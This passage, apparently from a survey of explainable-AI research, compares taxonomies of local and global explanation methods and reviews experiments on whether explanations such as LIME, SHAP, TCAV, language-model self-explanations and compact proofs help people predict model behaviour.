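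Two procedures can also give the same explanation when only one of them fits a model. In the earlier LIME example, which used four versions of one review, the best linear fit gave "never" a weight of 0.325 when the effects of "never" and "feel" depended on each other. Masking "never" lowered the probability of "negative" by 0.55 when "feel" was present and by 0.10 when it was absent, which also averages to 0.325. The fitted weight always equals the average effect when all four versions count equally and there is no penalty. Under Søgaard's definition, the same 0.325 is global if the program gets it by minimising an error and local if it gets it by averaging.

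### Does LIME escape?

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, and Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of an inductive function. Taken literally, his definition makes LIME global, but he classifies LIME as local and writes that the definition makes this clear.

Søgaard says this happens because local methods can be applied globally. Ribeiro and colleagues did this when they combined LIME explanations to describe a whole classifier, which may be why one taxonomy lists LIME as both local and global. Søgaard's reason explains why using LIME on many inputs doesn't make it a global method, but not why its fitting step doesn't make it one. Søgaard makes no explicit exception for LIME.

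One could make an exception for LIME, which creates its own sample by masking words in a single text and so doesn't need a representative collection of texts. Søgaard does say that local methods work on a sample of one. The definition might then be that a method is global if it fits parameters to a sample that goes beyond variations of one input. But then the range of inputs determines whether a method is global, as in Fossemò and colleagues' definition of scope, and the requirement to fit parameters adds little.

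The exception would also conflict with another of Søgaard's conclusions, that only global methods can be unfaithful. Søgaard argues that local methods only read off quantities, which people may misinterpret, and can't imitate a model badly because they don't imitate anything. But LIME's linear model does imitate the classifier, and it can do so badly. In the same example, it predicted a probability of about 1.01. So either LIME is local and a local method can be unfaithful, or LIME is global and the definition contradicts nearly every taxonomy, as well as LIME's name, in which the L stands for "local".

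Søgaard also distinguishes methods that use a backward pass through the model, for instance to compute gradients, from "forward" methods that don't. This distinction, too, is hard to apply. Søgaard lists influence functions and TCAV as forward methods, although the formulas for both contain gradients.

Søgaard makes a stronger case against the distinction between post-hoc and intrinsic methods. For an explanation of one prediction, "post-hoc" means after the model has made the prediction, but for a probe it means after training. If a researcher trained a probe alongside the model during the last round of training, neither label would clearly apply. This problem already arises with TracIn, which uses versions of the model saved at different points in training.

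### Taxonomies for different readers

Speith (2022) argues in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that taxonomies also disagree because they serve different readers. Speith looked at eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, without aiming for a systematic review, and found four ways of building a taxonomy.

| Approach | What it sorts by | Examples of categories | Readers it suits |
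|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | How a method gets information from the model | Altering the input; using the model's structure | Developers of new methods |
| Result-based | What a method produces | Feature importance; a simpler substitute model; examples | People choosing a method for an application |
| Conceptual | Several separate properties | Local or global; post-hoc or intrinsic | People who want an overview of the field |
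| Mixed | A combination of the above | Simplification; feature relevance; visual; local | Newcomers |

LIME appears in these taxonomies as a "surrogate model", as "explanation by simplification" and as "feature importance". The first two both refer to using a simple model to approximate a complicated one. The third describes LIME's output, which is the simple model's weights presented as importance scores. All three labels are accurate, but a newcomer might mistake them for conflicting accounts of how LIME works.

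Integrated Gradients has a similar problem. One taxonomy groups it with gradient-based methods, and another with methods that slightly alter the input. Both groupings fit because it computes gradients at a series of points between a baseline and the real input.

Mixed taxonomies are the most likely to mislead. The ones Speith reviewed list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as if a method could belong to only one of them. LIME belongs to all four, because it builds a simpler model, scores features, displays the scores in a chart and explains one prediction. Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they cover many methods, but also advises readers to treat them with caution. This seems odd, since newcomers are the least able to notice the overlaps.

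Søgaard found the same fault in several of the ten taxonomies. One lists "hidden semantics" next to "rules", although hidden semantics are something inside the model to be explained and rules are a form of explanation.

### Question, data, form and use

Most of the disputes involve four properties of a method: the question it answers, the data it needs, the form of its output and what people use it for. The table describes these properties for four disputed methods.

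| Method | Question | Data needed | Output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Which training examples affected this prediction? | One input and the training set | Training texts with scores | Tracing an error to the training data |
| TCAV | Does a concept raise the score of this class? | Examples of the concept, random examples and inputs from the class | A share between 0 and 1 | Checking for unwanted associations |
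| Challenge dataset | Which kinds of input does the model get wrong? | Test inputs written for the purpose | Accuracy on each kind of input | Finding shortcuts |
| Attribution graph | Which latent features led to this token? | One prompt and a transcoder trained on many texts | A graph | Forming hypotheses to test |

Each row mixes properties that sound local with properties that sound global. Influence functions explain one prediction, so Madsen and colleagues call them local. But they also need the whole training set, and Rajagopal and colleagues call explanations that draw on it global. An attribution graph is about one token but depends on a transcoder trained on many texts. Søgaard's definition is mostly about the data column, because fitting parameters requires a sample.

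Other mismatches arise because some taxonomies classify methods by the form of their output. Speith found that one taxonomy classifies counterfactuals as local explanations and another as explanations by example. These labels are compatible, since the first refers to the explanation's scope, a single prediction, and the second to its form, an example.

An explanation's use is an especially poor guide to its scope. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues associate local explanations with debugging and global ones with auditing and fairness. But a faithful explanation of a single rejected loan could reveal discrimination, and the HANS results helped researchers debug BERT.

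Two of the disagreements have other causes. Georgara and colleagues use only two categories, local and global, so they have to put explanations of a class in one of them. They may still agree with Madsen and colleagues about which inputs and outputs such an explanation covers. Shilpika and colleagues' third level combines scope with the object of the explanation, which may be the model's behaviour or its internal parts. Later in the same section, they list scope and object as separate dimensions. An attribution graph can then be local in scope with internal computation as its object, so it doesn't need its own level.

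Separating the properties doesn't settle every case. TCAV is still hard to place based only on the question it answers, because "class" has two meanings. But people can see that they disagree about the meaning of "class", not about what TCAV does.

### Describing methods in more detail

Sokol and Flach propose a fact sheet for each method, with 36 properties under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. Scope is only one of these properties. Others include whether the method explains data, a model or a prediction, what form the explanation takes, what it is for and where its information comes from.

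The completed sheet for LIME lists its target as predictions, its scope as local, its form as a visualisation and its main purpose as making a prediction more transparent, with debugging as a possible further use. LIME gets the information for its explanations by querying the model on sampled data. These entries are compatible, so LIME doesn't have to be classified as only a local method, a visual method or a debugging tool.

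The sheet also records a difference between the idea of LIME and the software. For tables of data, the standard program divides each feature into ranges, such as ages 15 to 18, and then samples from them. Sokol and Flach note that this sample looks more like a global neighbourhood than a local one, though LIME compensates by weighting by distance. A one-word label for scope would leave out this difference, which affects how much someone should trust the explanation as a description of one case.

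Another entry distinguishes how people obtain an explanation from how far it holds. An explanation of one prediction may also apply to a whole cohort or even the whole model. Sokol and Flach suggest measuring this by the share of inputs to which the explanation applies. If a rule that explains one film review also applies to 150 out of 1,000 reviews, its share is 0.15. This share is more informative than the label "local", but measuring it requires collecting and checking the 1,000 reviews.

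Sokol and Flach admit that filling in all 36 entries takes a lot of work. Some entries require experiments, and others have no single correct answer. Sokol and Flach suggest that researchers fill in the sheets gradually and share the work. They also want to keep the sheets online so that people can correct them as methods change.

Speith considers a list of more than 30 properties too long for an overview and proposes three other remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy, which keeps the usual distinctions, such as local versus global, and adds separate entries for how a method works, what it produces and the format of its output. A method can have several values in one entry. LIME, for example, produces both a simpler model and importance scores.

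The second remedy is a database that people can search by these properties. A psychologist who doesn't know what a gradient is could then look for methods that give visual explanations of feature importance.

The third is a decision tree that leads people to a suitable method through a series of questions. An early question might be whether the system already exists or still has to be designed. The same method can appear at the end of several branches, so a bank employee explaining one rejected loan and a developer comparing two classifiers might both arrive at LIME without needing to know its category.

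These remedies reduce the confusion, but classifying a method still takes judgement. Under the combined taxonomy, Speith classifies both counterfactuals and TCAV as measuring feature relevance, though counterfactuals use the input's own features and TCAV uses concepts that the user defines. But someone who sees a counterfactual as a complete alternative text, as Madsen and colleagues do, could just as reasonably classify it as an example. A database editor would have to choose one category or record both.

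### Why keep one simple ordering?

Putting methods in a single list leaves out some of their properties, but the list is easier to learn than a table of every combination. Five properties with three possible values each give 243 combinations, most of which would contain no methods. Someone new to the field can't learn much from a table like that, but can remember three levels and ask whether an explanation is about one output, one class or the whole model.

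Surveys and textbooks also have to present methods in some order. For most readers, the best order is by the question each method answers, because they know what they want to find out before they know which data or algorithm it requires. By this standard, influence functions and attribution graphs are local, TCAV is a class explanation and challenge datasets are global. Each method is listed once, and notes can mention the other categories it fits.

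Madsen and colleagues' table places influence functions in a row for local explanations and in a column for methods that need the training data. A single label would have to leave out one of these facts.

A simple ordering works only if its author uses the same criterion throughout. If the author switches to the data for influence functions and to the form of the output for counterfactuals, readers can't tell where to look for a method. The author should also state the criterion, because readers who see the word "global" in two papers otherwise can't tell whether it means the same thing in both.

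## Are more abstract explanations easier to understand and less faithful?

More abstract explanations aren't always easier for people to understand, or always less faithful to the model, although Madsen and colleagues expected both. Experiments haven't shown that abstraction by itself helps people predict what a model will do. Leaving out detail can make an explanation less faithful, but the size of this effect varies widely.

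A proper test would change an explanation's abstraction level while keeping its scope fixed. Most experiments with people have done the reverse, for example by comparing word scores for one review with word scores for a whole model.

### Five ways to explain one prediction

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) came closest to changing only the form of the explanation. It compared five methods that explain single predictions. LIME gave weights, and Anchor gave conditions under which the prediction would probably stay the same. A decision boundary method showed a series of edits that ended in a different prediction. A prototype method showed a similar example, and the fifth method combined the other four.

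The participants were 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of either a film-review classifier or a model that predicted from tables of personal data who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the correct label.

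The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell after they saw explanations. It groups the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

| Method | Reviews | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
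| Combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant, one for LIME on tabular data and one for prototypes in the counterfactual test. About one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no method worked. The margins of error were also wide, mostly 9 or 10 points, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

LIME gave the same kind of explanation for reviews and tables, but it helped much more with tables. Showing a whole example instead of weights made no consistent difference. That comparison is imperfect because the prototype method replaces the classifier's last layer and so explains a slightly different model.

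Explanations of several kinds can fail on the same test item. In one case, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but labelled it negative after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other changes were made. Anchor's explanation of the original prediction was the single word "bittersweet", which gave readers no information about reviews without that word. LIME gave the changed words tiny weights, so a reader would expect the label to stay the same. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

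Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings predicted the model's behavior better. People may therefore find an explanation clear without learning much from it.

### Forty words for a whole model

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let participants experiment with the model themselves. The model was a version of BERT trained to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which it did with 90% accuracy. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants had few preconceptions about what the model might be using.

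For each review, participants guessed the model's prediction and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence. They could see the confidence change as they typed. They were not allowed to change what the review said about the hotel, but they could, for instance, replace "My husband and I" with "We". Each person worked on 20 training reviews, where some groups saw explanations, and 10 test reviews without explanations.

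Two groups saw highlights from a local method, either LIME or Integrated Gradients. For the global explanation, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews. Another group saw highlights based on this model's weights, and one more group saw those highlights along with a list of the linear model's 20 strongest words for each label.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test predictions flipped | Average fall in confidence in the test |
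|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Linear model's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Weights and list of 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The group with the list flipped far more predictions than the group without explanations. The smaller improvement from the weights alone was not significant at the 5% level, and the local methods didn't help in the test at all.

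This is good evidence for a wider scope but weak evidence about abstraction, because every group's explanation consisted of important words. It also shows that a useful explanation can be noticeably unfaithful. The linear model's words were the most helpful, even though the model disagreed with BERT on about 12% of the additional reviews.

People paid attention to LIME's highlights. The first word they replaced was among the top fifth of LIME's highlighted words 67% of the time, compared with 51% for Integrated Gradients. But editing LIME's words reduced the model's confidence less.

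None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the model's predictions. This may be because guessing a prediction is harder than pushing it in one direction. To push a prediction, people only need to know a few words that the model associates with each label, but to guess it, they have to weigh all the words in the review.

### Will the network see a zebra?

An experiment with images seems to favour local explanations. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) combines TCAV with Integrated Gradients to measure how much a concept, such as stripes, contributes to a class score for one image. One version removes the concept from the network's activations and measures how far the class probability falls. If the probability of "zebra" drops from 0.9 to 0.6 without stripes, stripes score 0.3. Averaging these scores over many zebra photos gives an explanation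 of the class.

Seventy-eight machine-learning researchers and practitioners guessed, for 40 images, whether a network's top answer would be "zebra". One group had no explanations and guessed correctly 69% of the time. A second group saw how six concepts affected the zebra class in general and got 65%. A third group also saw the six concepts' scores for each image and got 82%.

Schrouff and colleagues call the second group's explanation global, but it is a class explanation by Madsen and colleagues' definition. Both explanations use the same concepts, so this experiment also changes scope but not abstraction.

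The third group had a big advantage because its scores described the prediction that people had to guess. High scores for "animal" and "striped" strongly hint that the network predicted "zebra". Hase and Bansal avoided such hints by testing people on different inputs from the ones they explained. No group saw only the local scores, so it's unclear how much the class explanation contributed to the 82%, although some participants reported using it to weight the local scores. On images that the network got wrong, where an explanation might be most useful, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, not a significant difference.

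The hotel and zebra results are compatible. In the hotel test, people faced new reviews without explanations, so they could only use general lessons about the model. In the zebra test, participants had an explanation of each image, and many of the images were unusual cases that a general description would not cover. Schrouff and colleagues say that their test may not have been suited to judging global explanations.

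### Feeling that you understand

People may not notice when local explanations have taught them little about the whole model. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied this with a model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Most participants had little practical knowledge of AI.

The explanations came from SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. The average risk was 32%, and having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could look through 16 applications at a time, load more and try out invented ones.

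In the online study, 107 people rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 4.33 after they saw only predictions and 4.75 after they explored the explanations. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanations. In a supervised study with 40 people, the average rating fell from 4.60 after the explanations to 3.73 at the end.

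The study shows that people's own sense of understanding is a poor measure of what a local explanation has taught them about a model. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the study varied neither scope nor abstraction and doesn't show that a global explanation would have worked better. It also doesn't show that the SHAP scores were useless, because nobody took the test without them.

### What these models leave out

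The loan model used seven features, and the others only had to choose a label. A language model may read thousands of words and write hundreds more, so the kind of explanation that is manageable for a classifier could be far too long or too simple for a language model.

The list of 40 words worked because a linear model could imitate the hotel-review classifier fairly well. A linear model of word counts could hardly imitate a chatbot that writes contracts and answers medical questions. Concepts in photos are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can see whether an animal has stripes, but it is harder to tell whether a paragraph contains something the model treats as sarcasm.

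Most importantly, none of these four experiments included the most abstract kind of local explanation, in which a language model writes its own explanation in ordinary sentences.

### Checking a reason against other questions

A model's explanation of one answer often implies how it would answer other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, its explanation implies that it would also say penguins can fly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used such implications to measure how well people can infer GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's other answers from their explanations, a property called counterfactual simulatability.

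For each explanation, language models wrote related questions. Human judges then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded questions for which it didn't. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer:

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

C* is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the answer people infer for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%.

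In one case, GPT-4 explained that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, average precision was between 77% and 84%, depending on the model and whether it wrote its reasoning before or after the answer. Random guessing would match the model's answer about half the time, so these explanations were informative but far from reliable. Writing the reasoning first made no clear difference.

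Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation implies answers to a more varied set of questions. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork". The correlation between generality and precision was close to zero, whereas precision should have fallen as generality rose if general explanations were less faithful. This is one of the few direct tests of the trade-off for free-text explanations. However, generality is closer to scope than to abstraction, because it measures the variety of inputs that an explanation covers.

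Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation either (0.01 to 0.02). Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more faithful.

### More confidence than accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they could read its explanation of the original answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

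An explanation helped people predict the model's answer to a follow-up question when it stated a criterion that also applied to that question. Sometimes people changed a correct prediction because the explanation included a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

Language model judges benefited much more. Across all the models and question types, the weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. On questions that people had also answered, a judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time. An experiment with such judges can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that people could use it.

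### Explanations by newer models

The largest recent test, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), used language models to make the predictions. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how it would answer about a second patient who differed in one or two respects.

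The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

A model's own explanation was also more helpful than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. Larger Qwen models gave better explanations of themselves than smaller ones, but the closed models showed no clear trend with size.

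Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predicting models get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

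That principle is abstract, easy to understand and a poor guide to what the model does. But the study compared having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't show whether abstract reasons mislead more often than concrete ones.

Some of these failures may also be due to chance, because Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single run is not conclusive evidence about faithfulness. If a model would answer "yes" in 80% of runs, an explanation that correctly implies "yes" would still fail 20% of single-run tests.

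A model can also explain itself in more concrete terms by proposing an edit to its input that would change its prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts such an explanation as faithful if the edit does change the prediction. The study also measures how small the edit is and how well it matches the words that people consider important. These explanations are easier to check than a general principle because one more run of the model is enough, but each one predicts the model's answer for only one other input.

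### Does leaving out detail make an explanation less faithful?

Two equally abstract explanations can differ in faithfulness. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, which it did almost perfectly. The bar's colour had nothing to do with the answer, yet according to TCAV, colour had a significant effect in two of the three layers. Their own method gave colour a score close to zero. Both methods explain the network with the same concepts, so abstraction can't explain why TCAV was wrong.

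An explanation can be simpler than a model and still match it on every input. For example, a network with thousands of weights might always return the larger of two numbers, and "it returns the larger number" would then be a short explanation with no exceptions. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* therefore goes too far in arguing that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs.

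Most simplifications do have exceptions, and the paper proves that these can become important when the inputs change. Suppose an explanation has nearly the same average error as the model, within ε, but is worse by δ on a certain kind of input. If a share λ of the old inputs is replaced by inputs of that kind, the explanation's error exceeds the model's by at least

λδ − ε.

The paper is about errors in predicting real outcomes, but the same argument works if the model's outputs are treated as the correct answers. The earlier surrogate that looked only for the word "good" agreed with its model on 96% of texts and was wrong about every text with "not". If half of the texts were replaced by ones with "not", the formula gives a minimum error of 0.5 × 1 − 0.04, or 46%, and the actual error would be 52%.

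### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured what is lost when an explanation is simplified but its scope stays the same. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs. Each model has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to.

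They used this explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some value b:

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here t is an input, l is the correct answer, M is the model, and f is 1 if the model is right and 0 otherwise. In the proof, we have to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained parts put the correct number 5 points ahead of its nearest rival. If we can show that the unexplained parts change that lead by at most 3 points, the model must be right. If we can only show that they change it by at most 6, we have to count a possible mistake, even if the real change is only 0.1.

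| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check three parts of the model separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the parts work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs generally give weaker guarantees, but the size of the loss varies. The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The last two proofs are about equally long, yet one guarantees twice as much as the other. Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations led to stronger guarantees.

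*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to test both the accuracy and the simplicity of any explanation of a model's mechanism. Testing both is more informative than testing either alone, because it is easy to make an explanation simple if nobody checks its accuracy.

However, a proof's length doesn't measure how easy the explanation is to understand. The idea that the model attends to the largest number and copies it is easy to follow, even though a proof with 2 million operations is too long to read. A weak guarantee also doesn't mean the explanation is wrong, because the unexplained parts may do little harm in practice.

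The worst-case assumptions become a bigger problem in larger models. Small unexplained effects in different parts could add up, and a proof that can't rule this out may guarantee almost nothing. Even in this experiment, Gross and colleagues used four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could feasibly check every case.
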